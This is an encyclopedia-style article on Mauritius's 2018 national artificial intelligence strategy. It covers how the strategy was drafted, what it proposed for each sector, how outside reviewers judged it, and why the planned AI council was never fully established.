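# Mauritius's 2018 artificial intelligence strategy and the Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Council

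## How the 2018 strategy was written, and by whom

The Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Strategy is a November 2018 government report on how the country could use artificial intelligence (AI) as a new source of economic growth. The Economic Development Board (EDB), the state agency for investment and economic planning, wrote it based on the meetings of a Working Group on AI. The group looked for sectors where AI might raise output, including manufacturing, health care, farming and transport, and recommended creating a Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Council (MAIC) to oversee AI projects.

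Mauritius was early in writing a national AI strategy, in which a government sets out where it wants AI to be used and what the state will do to get it there. *AI–Citizens’ relationship* (Hendawy and Ansari, 2023), a working paper that compares the Mauritian strategy with Egypt's, reports that Canada published its strategy in March 2017 and that by 2021 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated there were more than 200 national AI strategies and plans worldwide.

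### A services economy looking for another pillar

Mauritius has about 1.26 million people, according to TechCabal's *Mauritius’ new AI policy makes ethics mandatory, not optional*. Since independence in 1968, its economy has moved from sugar to manufacturing and then to services: tourism, banking, and what Mauritians call global business, meaning companies that register on the island and trade mostly elsewhere. Information technology came later. Yogida Sawmynaden, the minister of technology, communication and innovation, said the industry contributed up to 6% of GDP and called it the third pillar of the economy, News on Sunday reported.

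The government of the day had taken office in December 2014, according to the Government of Mauritius' *Budget Speech 2017/2018*. By 2018 Pravind Jugnauth was both prime minister and finance minister. He presented the 2018–19 budget on 14 June, and LEX Africa's *Budget Brief* (2018) summarised it the next day. His stated aim was to make Mauritius a high-income country. The speech, in MBC's *Budget 2018/2019*, lays out seven "pathways" to that status, the second of which includes AI, blockchain (shared digital ledgers) and financial technology, or fintech.

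Jugnauth described the economy as healthy, not in need of rescue. He told parliament that the IMF and the ratings agency Moody's had praised it, that unemployment had fallen from 7.3% in 2016 to 7.1% in 2017, and that growth would rise from 3.9% to 4.1%. *Time to deliver*, the accounting firm PwC's review of the same budget, shows that the government had also forecast 4.1% for each of the previous two years, and that growth had been 3.9% both times.

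The strategy took a gloomier view of the country's situation than the speech. Digital Watch's *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists its motives as falling productivity, a declining and ageing population, moderate growth and various social problems. The first two compound each other, because a country with a shrinking workforce can keep growing only if each worker produces more, and productivity was falling. AI was attractive as a way to raise output without adding workers.

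Global business was also under strain. In the same speech, Jugnauth spoke of the sector's "ever-increasing challenges" and announced that the financial regulator would stop issuing one class of offshore company licence from January 2019, to keep Mauritius in line with international norms. He did not connect this with AI, but tightening the rules on an old source of income gives a finance minister an obvious reason to look for a new one. He argued that digital technology lets small economies skip stages of industrial development that larger ones had to go through.

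### From the June budget to the report

The measures themselves are in a later part of the speech, also in MBC's *Budget 2018/2019*. Jugnauth promised 50 scholarships a year for students specialising in digital technologies, and support for the University of Mauritius to double its intake in computer science and software engineering to 240. He announced money to teach coding to 2,000 more primary pupils and 2,500 more secondary students, and a special electricity rate for accredited data centres rated Tier 3 or above, a grade for how well a centre keeps running when equipment fails. He also said the government was setting up the MAIC. So the council, which later accounts treat as the strategy's main recommendation, was already government policy five months before the date on the report, and was not the working group's idea.

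The next step was a steering committee, described most fully in the OECD's *Mauritius AI Strategy* (2025), an entry in its online register of AI policies. The Secretary to the Cabinet, the country's senior civil servant, chaired the committee, whose job was to oversee and coordinate "specific budget measures". This may well be the committee Jugnauth had announced in the June speech, which was to sit under the Prime Minister's Office, include representatives of the relevant ministries, and keep the digitisation of public services coherent and on time. The two descriptions are similar but do not quite match, and he announced a separate steering committee, under the same office, for his financial sector plan.

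The Working Group on AI was one of three working groups that reported to the Secretary to the Cabinet's committee. The OECD entry does not identify the other two, but they may have covered blockchain and fintech, which the budget grouped with AI. The AI group met seven times over a month. The finance ministry provided logistical and administrative support. The EDB, as secretariat, ran the group's business and was responsible for writing the report.

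Seven sessions, fewer than two a week, were not many for a plan that covered half a dozen industries as well as skills, incentives and regulation. The result therefore depended heavily on the EDB, the investment promotion agency that did the writing between sessions. The technology ministry's role is less clear. The OECD entry gives it primary responsibility for developing the strategy, but the entry's account of the drafting describes work only by the finance ministry and the EDB. Jugnauth was both prime minister and finance minister, so the whole process ran through offices that answered to him.

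This account calls for some caution because it probably rests on a single official version. Mauritius's own contact point added the entry to the register in July 2025, nearly seven years after the events, and its wording ("This report follows Government's dedication…") reads as if it was copied from the strategy's opening pages. Digital Watch and Hendawy and Ansari describe the process in much the same terms, probably because they drew on the same pages. There is no particular reason to doubt the account, but no minutes or participant's recollection support it.

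### Who the people were

Jugnauth was prime minister and finance minister. Sawmynaden had held the technology portfolio since at least July 2017, when he opened a public discussion on a digital plan for 2030 that *What digital innovations for Mauritius in 2030?* describes. François Guibert was chief executive of the EDB, the agency that wrote the report.

None of the three accounts of the drafting names the Secretary to the Cabinet, the chair of the working group or any of its members, and they describe the membership differently. The OECD entry says members came from "different ministries and background", while Digital Watch calls the group multidisciplinary. Hendawy and Ansari, in a table of those involved in each country's strategy, list "senior ministers and advisors" together with the finance ministry. Theirs is the most specific description but also the oddest, since ministers do not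 normally sit in a group that reports to a civil servant. Officials and ministerial advisers seem likelier. A second register entry, the OECD's *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence AI Strategy* (2025), credits the strategy to "multiple public and private stakeholders", which would mean that businesses took part, but it does not name them.

George Chung, who advised the Prime Minister's Office on economics, and Avinash Meetoo, a senior adviser in Sawmynaden's ministry, were both on stage at the conference where Jugnauth announced the group's work, according to Defimedia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a Mauritian press report. They are the sort of people one would expect in such a group, but Defimedia does not say that they were members.

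Without a membership list, nobody can tell whether the group included anyone who had built an AI system, or anyone from the hospitals, farms and factories it was planning for.

### The World AI Show

That conference was the World AI Show, the series' first edition in Africa. It ran together with a Blockchain Summit from 28 to 30 November 2018 at the InterContinental Resort in Balaclava, on the north-west coast. Trescon, a commercial events company, organised it with the technology ministry and the EDB, and Defimedia put attendance at around 500. The World AI Show's announcement, *Mauritius’ Hon. PM Pravind Jugnauth to address the Vision 2030*, gives only 28 and 29 November, perhaps because it leaves out the summit. It also includes a quotation about Mauritius as a beacon of hope, attributed to an unfilled placeholder, "(name of the person or ministry)".

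Much of the programme was typical of a trade show. A Huawei vice-president said that safety has to come before smart cities. The founder of an Indian company selling satellite crop monitoring said that a 10% rise in sugar-cane yields could free 12,000 acres for other crops. Chung and Meetoo's part was a live chat with Sophia, a humanoid robot from Hanson Robotics. On the opening day the EDB, which was then drafting the national strategy, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI and other new sources of growth with Huawei, a technology supplier and one of the show's sponsors.

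Sarvapali Ramchurn, a Mauritian-born professor of AI at the University of Southampton, took a more sober view when Defimedia interviewed him there. He said a country needs qualified people, data in the right form, and knowledge of its own requirements to put AI to work. He suggested starting with water, electricity, disaster response and care for the elderly, but added that not all the problems in these areas required AI. He said full implementation might take about 15 years.

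At the opening of the World AI Show, Jugnauth announced that a working group had been preparing a roadmap for AI after a diagnosis of the local situation, and that participants would peer-review the first copy in sessions during the show. The roadmap was therefore still a draft, although the World AI Show (2018) website advertised the event with talk of "deploying a definitive AI & Blockchain Industrial Strategy". Defimedia does not report a launch, or say who the reviewers were or what they changed.

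The review began on 28 November and the strategy is dated November 2018, which leaves almost no time for revision. Either the reviewers changed very little, or the cover carries the draft's date and the finished text came out later. Later writers disagree about the date, which fits the second explanation. Hendawy and Ansari say the report was published in November 2018. Hadebe and Chetty (2025), in *Decoding Mauritius’ National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens*, give "2018/2019". *Machine Intelligence in Africa* (2024), a survey of research and policy across the continent, gives 2019. There is good evidence that a draft was presented publicly in the last days of November, but not that the strategy was formally launched there or anywhere else.

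### Was it Africa's first?

Mauritius was the first African country to publish a national AI strategy, whichever of these dates is correct. *Empowering Africa* (2024), a review of AI adoption on the continent, puts Mauritius first, followed by Egypt in July 2021. *Machine Intelligence in Africa* gives Mauritius a later date but still places it two years ahead of Egypt and three ahead of Tunisia. As late as September 2023, Hendawy and Ansari counted only Mauritius and Egypt as African countries with a publicly available strategy. They listed Tunisia among the countries still drafting one, with Kenya, Ghana, Rwanda, Morocco and South Africa. The two surveys conflict on Tunisia, but Hendawy and Ansari's list is more likely to be out of date because it relies on a 2020 compilation.

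Mauritius published first, but Kenya or South Africa may have started earlier. Kenya appointed a task force of 11 experts from government agencies, business and universities to work out how the technology could be used, and South Africa set up a presidential commission on the "fourth industrial revolution" as a step towards a national AI plan. Hendawy and Ansari don't say when either body was set up, so it is unclear from their paper whether officials in either country were at work before the Mauritian group held its seven sessions. Mauritius may simply have been quicker, since a small government with one agency drafting the report can finish sooner than a larger one that takes longer to choose a committee.

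In a survey of national strategies, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR (2020) separated those that governments announced with specific policies and money from those that offered only guidance for later policy. Its example of the first kind is France, where in March 2018 President Macron announced €1.5 billion for research institutes, open data and start-ups. Mauritius's 2018 strategy belongs to the second kind. It had no dedicated funding and no robust implementation plan, according to the second OECD entry, whose text also came from the Mauritian side.

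The order in which countries published strategies is also a poor guide to which of them were building AI. *Machine Intelligence in Africa* lists a national AI school in Algeria and national AI centres in Ghana and Nigeria, but none of these three countries appears in its table of countries with a strategy. Hendawy and Ansari compare Egypt and Mauritius on an OECD measure of each country's share of contributions to AI projects. Egypt's share rose from 0.8% in 2019 to nearly 2% in 2022, while Mauritius's rose slightly from 2020. Mauritius's lower share is unsurprising because Egypt has about 80 times as many people, but Egypt's share was already rising before it had a strategy to publish.

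## What the 2018 strategy proposed

The Working Group on AI planned in two stages. In the short term, the government would start AI projects in several industries to show that the technology worked and to build support for more. Digital Watch reports that in the medium to long term, AI was meant to become a pillar of the economy in its own right and contribute significantly to GDP.

These stages differ more than they seem to. A sugar estate that uses AI to irrigate its fields gets more out of farming, and a pilot project can show that fairly quickly. For AI to be a pillar of the economy like tourism and banking, Mauritian companies would have to sell AI products and services, mostly abroad, because the home market is so small. A successful irrigation pilot is weak evidence that they could sell them.

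The group was confident partly because Mauritius had moved early and done well in other industries. A passage from the 2018 report, quoted by Hendawy and Ansari, gives textiles, information technology and the port as examples. It attributes the success in textiles to the right framework, and the success in information technology to adequate infrastructure and workers. The report's recommendations on incentives, skills and regulation take the same approach. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but AI depends much more on scarce specialists than textiles did.

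The strategy also reviews other countries' strategies, including South Korea's and Britain's, and notes that mastering AI is expensive and that each country therefore concentrates on different parts of the problem. This is a reason for a small island to choose one or two areas, but the strategy covers manufacturing, health care, fintech, agriculture, the ocean economy, transport, energy and government services.

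### The sectors and their projects

According to the OECD, the report includes an analysis of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats (SWOT) for six of these sectors: agriculture, health, fintech, transport, manufacturing and the ocean economy.

One can piece together a SWOT analysis for fintech from the passages that Hendawy and Ansari quote and from the group's recommendations. The strengths are strong institutions, a booming financial industry, good communications networks, and companies already working in mobile payments, e-banking, automated investment advice and trade finance. The weaknesses are a shortage of AI expertise, which the OECD lists among the country's general problems, and regulations that the group considered out of date. The opportunity is the African market, which Mauritius could serve as a regional fintech hub. The quoted passages are upbeat and contain little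 about threats, but the strain on global business that Jugnauth had described in June is a likely one.

Fintech is also the sector where AI could most plausibly grow from pilot projects into a pillar of the economy. Mauritius already sold financial services to foreigners, so a bank or fund manager that used AI well could offer the resulting services to its existing customers.

The health proposals were also partly aimed at foreign patients. The report describes medical tourism, in which patients travel abroad for treatment, as one of the fastest-growing sectors, and calls for better healthcare infrastructure to serve it. It also mentions the ageing of the world's population and the use of AI to diagnose disease. A summary of the strategy on the Commonwealth's policy site adds that AI was to help health care and biotechnology skip stages of development, as Jugnauth hoped the whole economy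 would. Hendawy and Ansari object that the report does not explain how AI would improve access to care for everyone who lives in Mauritius. Their objection is fair, because a hospital can do well by treating paying visitors without treating more residents.

The agricultural projects are more concrete: smart irrigation, crop monitoring by remote sensing, drones, and cold storage that farmers could manage from a website or phone. The drafters expected these tools to "boost tremendously the agricultural sector in Mauritius". Hendawy and Ansari quote no yield or cost figures with this prediction.

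The strategy covers transport in the most detail. AI would forecast demand for public transport, adjust services after accidents and emergencies, and help planners reduce rush-hour congestion. The most practical idea is to use AI to model how a proposed road or other new infrastructure would affect traffic. The strategy also notes that cities had been slow to adopt traffic-sensing systems because of the cost, the number of parties who have to cooperate, and public worries about privacy. Much of this material is about other places, so a Mauritian transport official would have had to work out which parts applied to a small island. For example, it describes Delhi's plan to spend about 10 billion rupees on traffic management and explains why self-driving lorries that work in one country may not work in another.

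The proposals for the remaining sectors are less detailed. The Commonwealth lists AI projects to make manufacturing more efficient and competitive, improve the energy sector, and support the ocean economy, which includes industries such as fishing and shipping. It does not name a specific factory process, power station or port where the work might begin.

For government services, the strategy proposed chatbots to answer citizens' questions, software to search and draft documents, systems to monitor public spending for fraud as it happens, and virtual assistants to summarise citizens' feedback for lawmakers. Its advice for governments includes getting citizens' input, being careful with privacy, and avoiding "AI decision making". Under that advice, a chatbot could explain how to apply for a benefit, but an official would still decide who gets it.

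Three of the projects would use blockchain for tax payments, land registration and the management of health insurance. A blockchain is a shared ledger whose entries are hard to alter afterwards. This has some appeal for land, where a family can lose its house because of a forged or altered record, and for health insurance, where insurers, hospitals and patients all rely on the same claims. The case for tax is less clear, because the government collects the money and can keep the records in an ordinary database. None of the three projects needs AI, and they are probably in the report because Jugnauth's budget had treated AI, blockchain and fintech as a single source of growth.

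### Money and skills

The working group wanted the state to support start-ups in AI and fintech. The methods the Commonwealth lists include tax credits, grants that cover part of the cost of staff training, and matching grants, in which the government adds to what a company itself spends. The list also includes equity financing, in which an investor takes a share of the company instead of lending to it, and measures to get companies to invest their profits in AI.

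These incentives suit different companies. A tax credit is worth little to a start-up with no profits to tax, unless the government pays it out in cash, and a matching grant requires founders to have money already. Equity financing suits new companies best, and Mauritius needed it. Using OECD data, Hendawy and Ansari found that Egypt had done better than Mauritius at attracting venture capital for AI, and that both were far behind the rest of the world. The Commonwealth gives no rates, limits or total cost for any of these incentives.

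On skills, the group recommended bringing in foreign experts first, since Mauritius had few of its own. In the medium term, it wanted an AI campus for about 100 students, with a specially designed programme and support from local universities and international specialists. Universities would also review their elective courses and make programming compulsory in every subject. The group also recommended better science and mathematics teaching, national training programmes and lifelong learning.

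The sequence makes sense, because an AI campus cannot open without teachers. The campus was small, at well under half the yearly computing intake that the June budget had promised for the University of Mauritius. Compulsory coding was more ambitious, because it would have affected every department of every university, and each would have needed staff who could teach it.

Hendawy and Ansari criticise the skills plan for covering only workers and ignoring members of the public, who also need to know how to use digital services. This is overstated, since both the Commonwealth and Digital Watch list awareness campaigns among the strategy's main areas, and Digital Watch gives their purpose as public trust and AI literacy. But a campaign that tells people about AI does not teach a pensioner to use an online health service, so the criticism is right about practical digital skills.

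### Ethics and the law

The group recommended a permanent committee to keep the use of AI ethical. It also wanted the government to speed up an Intellectual Property Bill. Companies that write software or train AI systems need to know what they can own, and foreign investors are likely to ask about this before investing.

In financial regulation, the working group was adding to a reform that had begun without it. The group identified mobile payments, crowdfunding and crowdlending (loans from many small lenders through a website) as areas where old rules were an obstacle. According to MBC's text of his budget speech, Jugnauth had already announced a committee to handle "sandbox" licences, which let a company try out a new financial product under supervision when the usual rules do not fit it. He had also promised new licences for businesses that store or trade digital assets.

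The group wanted a special working group to make the "necessary amendments" to data protection law, but the Commonwealth does not explain what they were. The amendments could have given people more control over their data or companies more freedom to use it. The timing is odd because the Data Protection Act of 2017 had only come into force in January 2018. *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (2024) criticises Mauritius for having no strategy to update its data protection rules, although the 2018 report did recommend an update without settling its content.

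The strategy was more tentative about open data, meaning government datasets that anyone may reuse. It said only that a policy direction on open data "should be considered" and that the government might set up a data centre. This is surprisingly weak, since nearly every project in the report depends on data. A traffic model needs records of journeys, and an irrigation system needs measurements of soil and weather. The pilots would have little data to work with if ministries did not release or share what they had.

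### Two outside assessments

Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights organisation, published the more practical of two detailed assessments in *Digital Policy Digest, No. 2 of 2023* (Ndlovu, Wanjiru and Sani, 2024). Wanjiru and Sani wrote the part on Mauritius, which covers events up to August 2023. They assessed whether the strategy was technically feasible and affordable, whether politicians and the public would support it, and whether the government had the capacity to carry it out.

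Their main technical objection is that the report lacks a proper assessment of where Mauritius stood. They wanted an inventory of the AI systems and skills the country already had, a judgement of how much risk it was willing to take, and a study of its competitors. The SWOT analyses cover some of this, but a SWOT table can show that expertise is low without showing how many engineers there are or where they work, which a government planning a campus for 100 students would need to know.

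Wanjiru and Sani also describe the working group's membership, which the official accounts leave out. Of its nine members, four came from the Prime Minister's Office and the finance and technology ministries, two from state agencies, one from a university, and two from research and informatics. Only one was a woman. Senior ministers therefore probably did not sit in the group, although Hendawy and Ansari's table implies that they did. The membership also supports another of Wanjiru and Sani's objections. They found that the strategy relied heavily on private companies to invest in AI, but that the private sector had little part in writing it, so officials were guessing what would persuade businesses to invest.

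They complain that the report does not deal with AI's effects on employment, competition or taxation. A country with a shrinking workforce has less reason to fear labour-saving machines, as the working group might have replied, but individual workers such as bank clerks could still lose their jobs. The training grants and lifelong learning could help these workers, although the group seems to have meant them mainly to supply companies with skills.

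Wanjiru and Sani also wanted a data protection plan for each proposed project. The special working group on the law does not address their concern, because a health insurance ledger and a traffic camera raise different privacy problems under any general law.

Their assessment of the politics is more favourable but less convincing. They rate the strategy highly because the political elite supported it, but they define political viability by whether later governments would take it up, and support from the government that commissioned the plan is poor evidence of that. They expect the public to approve because the projects would improve daily life, though they acknowledge that there was hardly any polling. Their favourable view of the state's capacity rests partly on their belief that the MAIC had been working since 2019, which the OECD's account contradicts.

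Hadebe and Chetty's analysis for Research ICT Africa, a research organisation in Cape Town, starts from justice. It uses the nine lines of inquiry in *RIA Just AI Framework of Inquiry*, which Chetty and Sey designed for African conditions. Their topics range from structural inequality to democratic governance and the environment. Chetty therefore helped write both the framework and the analysis that applies it, and the framework's designers had not yet tested it with policymakers and civil society groups.

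Hadebe and Chetty accept that the country's digital ambitions were realistic, given its high internet use and advanced technology sector. Their objection is that the strategy concentrates on productivity and innovation and does not build in human rights, inclusion or sustainability. They warn that it could reinforce existing inequalities and leave many Mauritians behind. They recommend three main changes:

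- the government should require human rights impact assessments, which examine whom a system might harm;
- training programmes should provide for gender equity and for people with disabilities;
- there should be standard measurements of AI's own environmental footprint.

The 2018 report partly addresses some of this. Its ethics committee could have carried out the impact assessments, though nothing suggests that the group intended this. The report also describes grants for research on vulnerable groups, equal opportunities and the environment, but such research would not give vulnerable groups places on an AI course. The passage reads like the terms of a general research scheme, and may well describe the Social Innovation Research Grant Scheme that Wanjiru and Sani list among the country's incentives.

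The group suggested using AI for environmental protection, but this does not account for the electricity that AI consumes. The June budget had offered data centres a special electricity rate.

Hendawy and Ansari reached a similar view by counting words. They found "infrastructure" 20 times in the Mauritian report and "citizen" ten times, but "equal" and "accessible" only once each, and "equality" and "inequality" not at all. The one use of "accessible" describes farming technology. Words related to equality appear seven times in Egypt's strategy. Word counts are a crude measure, because a report can discuss fairness in other words, and Hendawy and Ansari note that the Mauritian group discussed social inclusion. Still, the counts fit the general picture of a document about growth written by economic officials.

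Some of these criticisms judge the 2018 strategy by a later standard. *Machine Intelligence in Africa* notes that UNESCO's member states adopted their recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. Governments writing strategies before then had fewer models to copy, which is a better excuse for the lack of human rights assessments than for a training plan that doesn't mention women or disabled people.

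### No plan and no budget

A government could have added most of these safeguards later, but the lack of a way to carry out the strategy was more serious. Besides the missing funding and implementation plan, the strategy had no clearly defined accountability, according to the OECD entry. For example, the report gave no cost or target opening date for an AI campus, and no particular official would have to explain why if it never opened.

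The proposals could have been expensive, since foreign experts, matching grants and a new campus all require spending, and tax credits reduce revenue. OECD records do not show how much the government set aside, and one of the two register entries lists the availability of budget information as "Don't know". Wanjiru and Sani noted that in 2023, nearly five years after the report, the government had not released a detailed budget. They suggested starting with projects that would soon pay for themselves, such as making public services more efficient. This would have suited the group's plan to begin with pilots, and would have required someone to choose among them.

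The Mauritius Times commentary *Mauritius's AI Ascent* says more bluntly that the old roadmap had "a vision but no implementation strategy". It places this in a long tradition of speeches about turning Mauritius into various kinds of hub.

According to Digital Watch, the working group proposed that the MAIC define a roadmap with the EDB, then oversee the projects and measure their effects. Leaving the details to specialists was defensible because the group had met only seven times, but it meant that the choice of pilots, the timetable and the division of responsibilities had to wait for a council that did not yet exist.

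## What became of the council and the recommendations, 2019 to 2024

The working group wanted a small MAIC, which would have had ten members, according to the OECD. In MBC's text of the June 2018 budget speech, the members were to be people from the public and private sectors and international experts. Jugnauth wanted them to "spearhead and drive AI related activities" and advise the government.

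The council's tasks, as listed by Digital Watch, include the roadmap, overseeing projects, measuring their effects and getting the various parties to cooperate. This is a lot for ten people, some of them presumably living abroad. Measuring an irrigation project's economic effect takes staff and data, and the published summaries of the strategy mention no staff or budget for the council, nor any power to make a ministry run a pilot. The council would also have had to judge projects it had steered itself.

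The technology ministry made the same promise in its long-term plan. Digital Watch's *Digital Mauritius 2030* lists establishing the MAIC among the plan's actions on innovation, alongside promoting robotics and fintech. According to the Commonwealth's summary of the plan, the council would encourage the use of "AI and emerging technologies", a wider remit than the budget speech had suggested. The government eventually created a council with this wider remit.

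### Whether the MAIC ever existed

Defimedia reported that Jugnauth told the World AI Show in November 2018 that his last budget had laid the foundation for new technologies, starting with the setting up of the council. He probably meant that he had announced the council, not that it already existed, because the working group was then recommending that the government create it. He had also given the working group the job of writing the roadmap, for which the council would have been the obvious choice had it been operating.

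Two later accounts suggest that the council never became fully established. The OECD entry describes it as "never fully institutionalized". Kwet Ng, a Mauritian AI specialist interviewed by Sivaramen (2026) in *Before AI Shapes Mauritius*, made the narrower point that the government never gave the council powers set out in law, and that seven years therefore passed without enforceable AI governance. Ng is campaigning for a Mauritian AI Act and a regulator with legal powers, so the council's lack of such powers matters most to him.

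Both statements are consistent with an informal council that met a few times. In their assessment of the strategy, Wanjiru and Sani believed that the MAIC had been working since 2019. iAfrica goes further and describes a council that is chaired by the technology ministry and oversees disease surveillance, including dengue monitoring, and smart irrigation on 40% of sugar-cane farms.

The iAfrica page is hard to trust. It puts the contribution of sugar-cane farms at 15% of GDP, which would be very high for a services economy. It gives the funding for the government's digital plan as $50 million in one place and $50 million a year in another. It also credits AI irrigation with raising yields by 15% and exports by $30 million. If only the 40% of farms with smart irrigation gained, the national crop would have grown by about 6%. A $30 million increase would then imply sugar exports of around $500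 million a year, which is about 3% of an economy of roughly $15 billion, far below the 15% the page gives.

Ng repeats several of these figures, including the higher yields, the extra exports and a count of about 30 AI start-ups. This does little to confirm them, since he and iAfrica probably took them from the same source. The two disagree about the council. The iAfrica page may describe a council that the ministry had only planned.

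None of these accounts names a chair or member, or gives the date of a meeting. Most likely, the government announced the MAIC but never appointed it, or at most brought some people together without a legal basis. Cabinet decisions and parliamentary answers from 2018 to 2021 are the best place to check, because they would normally mention an appointment or a budget.

The OECD's register was slow to reflect any of this. In November 2024, the OECD's *AI in Mauritius* still described the government as about to set up a "task force" to write a roadmap, monitor projects and quantify their effects on society and the economy, the same tasks as the MAIC's. The description probably dates from 2018, so it is weak evidence about what happened between then and 2024.

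### Who was in charge

Jugnauth remained prime minister until November 2024, so a change of government cannot explain the council's failure. The technology minister did change, however, from Yogida Sawmynaden, who held the post when the working group reported, to Deepak Balgobin, who had replaced him by 2021, according to a government press release carried that year by the business news site Zawya. Balgobin was still minister on 2 February 2023, when Kona Yerukunondu (2023), in *Launch of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Powered Due Diligence Platform*, welcomed him to an event at the Financial Services Commission (FSC), which regulates financial companies other than banks.

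The COVID-19 pandemic, whose difficulties the 2021 press release mentions, is a better excuse, but it does not explain the lack of an AI council in 2019. That year the government set up the Mauritius Research and Innovation Council (MRIC), which began work on 1 September under a 2019 Act and describes itself as the "apex body" advising the government on applied research and innovation. The government could evidently create a council by law within a year of the 2018 strategy when it wanted to. The MRIC may also have made an AI council seem less urgent, since ministers could now ask it for advice on new technology.

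### The Mauritius Emerging Technologies Council

The government returned to the idea in a broader form. Zawya reported that Balgobin, at a press conference on his ministry's work in 2021, listed the promulgation of the Mauritius Emerging Technologies Council Bill among the year's achievements. The Mauritius Emerging Technologies Council (METC) dates from 2022, so Parliament may have passed the law the year before the council started.

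The OECD's *Mauritius AI Council* (2025), the register's entry on the METC, gives it four strategic objectives:

- to boost the digital ecosystem, with a focus on emerging technologies;
- to support innovation that uses them;
- to advise the government on policy;
- to form partnerships with industry.

The entry also quotes the council's more detailed legal objects. The METC advises on national policies and strategies, on research and training, and on the conditions that new technologies need. It promotes uses of these technologies that suit the country's economic and social aims. Its most practical task is to "facilitate and coordinate the implementation of ready-made emerging technologies solutions".

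These objects differ from the plan for the MAIC in two important ways. They include no duty to measure the technology's effects on the economy or society, which was half the purpose of the MAIC. Their emphasis on ready-made products also fits only the first stage of the 2018 strategy, since software bought from abroad would not give Mauritian companies anything of their own to sell.

The objects do not mention AI by name. A second OECD entry describes AI as part of the METC's "unofficial" mandate, which is odd because any ordinary definition of emerging technologies would include AI. The word probably means that nobody had formally assigned the council to carry out the 2018 strategy. The same entry mentions an initiative to develop AI policies based on the strategy but gives no details of the outcome.

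The METC's executive director was Vrigesh Futta, who had worked at the technology research company Gartner and advised mining, finance, retail and government organisations across Africa. Blockchain HTWK Konferenz's *Keynote Speaker* and a 2024 biography from ShiftXchange, another conference, both introduce him in that role. Neither biography names the council's chair or members, nor does the OECD entry.

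The council's best-documented work is a week of events in May 2024. EDB Mauritius mentioned beforehand that the council and the technology ministry planned an AI Summit for 8 and 9 May. From 9 to 12 May the METC held the Mauritius Emerging Tech Exhibition in Pailles, near the capital, where visitors could try augmented reality, virtual reality and robotics. According to MRIC's *Mauritius Emerging Tech Exhibition (METX)*, the MRIC had a booth there to present a scheme for new businesses and the country's first small satellite. An exhibition may well interest people in technology, and the 2018 strategy had asked for awareness campaigns, but it does not test the technology in use, as a hospital pilot with measured results would.

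The OECD calls the METC a "broader evolution" of the MAIC but acknowledges that the METC has not focused on carrying out the 2018 recommendations. It says this is partly because they would require a lot of money and cooperation between sectors. This is believable, though the working group could have foreseen both problems in 2018, and a coordinating council was meant to secure that cooperation.

In July 2025 the register listed the METC as active, but under the title "Mauritius AI Council", with its real name in a separate field. Anyone who looks only at the titles will conclude that Mauritius has had an AI council since 2022. The Government of Mauritius' *National AI Strategy 2025-2030* mentions neither council in its short passage on the country's digital history, which refers to a computing office founded in 1971 and a law of 1988, then goes straight to the present.

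### The record of each recommendation

For most of the recommendations, the evidence is either missing or points to something that the government might have done anyway.

| Recommendation in 2018 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Council for AI (MAIC) | Never fully set up; the METC began in 2022 with a wider remit |
| AI campus for about 100 students | The OECD entries mention no campus |
| Permanent ethics committee | The OECD entries mention no committee |
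| Grants and tax incentives for AI start-ups | General innovation schemes through the MRIC; no AI scheme in the OECD entries |
| Faster intellectual property law | Parliament passed an Industrial Property Act in 2019 |
| Changes to data protection law | Ng still cited the 2017 Act as the governing law in 2026 |
| A policy on open data | Included in the ministry's digital plan; no national data-sharing framework by 2026, according to Ng |
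| Pilot projects in several sectors | Government chatbots and an AI platform at the FSC |

The Industrial Property Act is the clearest example of a law passed after the group had asked for one. But the Bill was already under way when the group asked the government to speed it up, so the strategy added some pressure at most.

Skills are harder to assess because the figures are poor. According to iAfrica, 20 training programmes were to certify 5,000 AI professionals by 2024, with help from Huawei and the online course company Coursera. Ng gives the same number and deadline but attributes them to the 2025–26 budget, an unlikely source because it came after the deadline. Neither account shows that 5,000 people earned a certificate. The Government of Mauritius acknowledges in its new strategy that the country has only a "constrained pool of highly specialised AI talent", a problem it also had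 in 2018.

Ng told Sivaramen that Article 38 of the 2017 data protection Act gives people a remedy when a computer makes a decision about them. But the Act offers no guidance on what counts as an adequate explanation, so a bank that rejects a mortgage application on the basis of an AI credit score could give the applicant almost any reason. The special working group on data protection might have closed gaps like this. Ng also said that Mauritius had no coherent way to make public data on health, transport and farming available to researchers. The 2018 strategy had proposed pilots in all three fields.

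### Pilots, the sandbox and the advisory rules

The government started some projects that resemble the strategy's proposals. In 2021 Balgobin announced chatbots for the government's main website, the Citizen Support Portal and the Civil Status Office, which registers births, marriages and deaths. He expected the first phase to finish in mid-February 2022. A second phase would extend chatbots to 20 ministries and departments over 12 months. This is the closest match in the record to a specific proposal in the 2018 report, which had suggested chatbots to answer citizens' questions. However, governments worldwide were buying chatbots by then, and Zawya's report of the announcement does not mention the strategy.

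The FSC's platform is a clearer example of AI in use. It helps with due diligence, the background checks that regulators and banks make on the people and companies they deal with. At the launch in February 2023, Balgobin (2023) described it as a collaboration between the FSC and the company Anglo Nanotech, and as the first project completed under the Public Sector Transformation Scheme, which the MRIC funded. A pilot therefore went ahead in finance, the sector where the 2018 strategy was most plausible, with money from a general innovation council. The working group had wanted pilots in the short term, but this first project came more than four years after the strategy.

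A public-sector sandbox had come earlier, in 2020. It lets companies and business incubators from Mauritius or abroad offer a public body a minimum viable product, a basic version with just enough features for the body to judge whether it is suitable. According to the OECD's *AI initiatives from Mauritius*, the aim is to let the body make this judgement with as little effort and expense as possible. The scheme differs from the financial "sandbox" licences in Jugnauth's 2018 budget.

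The framework would have suited the working group's approach well, because a ministry that wanted a traffic model could have tested a simple one before paying for the full system. But the framework covers innovative technology of any kind, and the OECD's description does not link it to the 2018 strategy. The description also omits how many companies took part and whether any of them brought an AI product.

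On 18 June 2021 the FSC issued the Financial Services (Robotic and Artificial Intelligence Enabled Advisory Services) Rules, which created a licence for firms that give financial advice through computer programs "with limited human intervention". It also introduced or amended rules on investment advice, soliciting customers and fees to accommodate the new licence. Sovereign Group's *Mauritius issues AI-enabled advisory services rules* quotes Dhanesswurnath Thakoor, the FSC's chief executive, who hoped the licence would encourage existing firms to try new lines of business.

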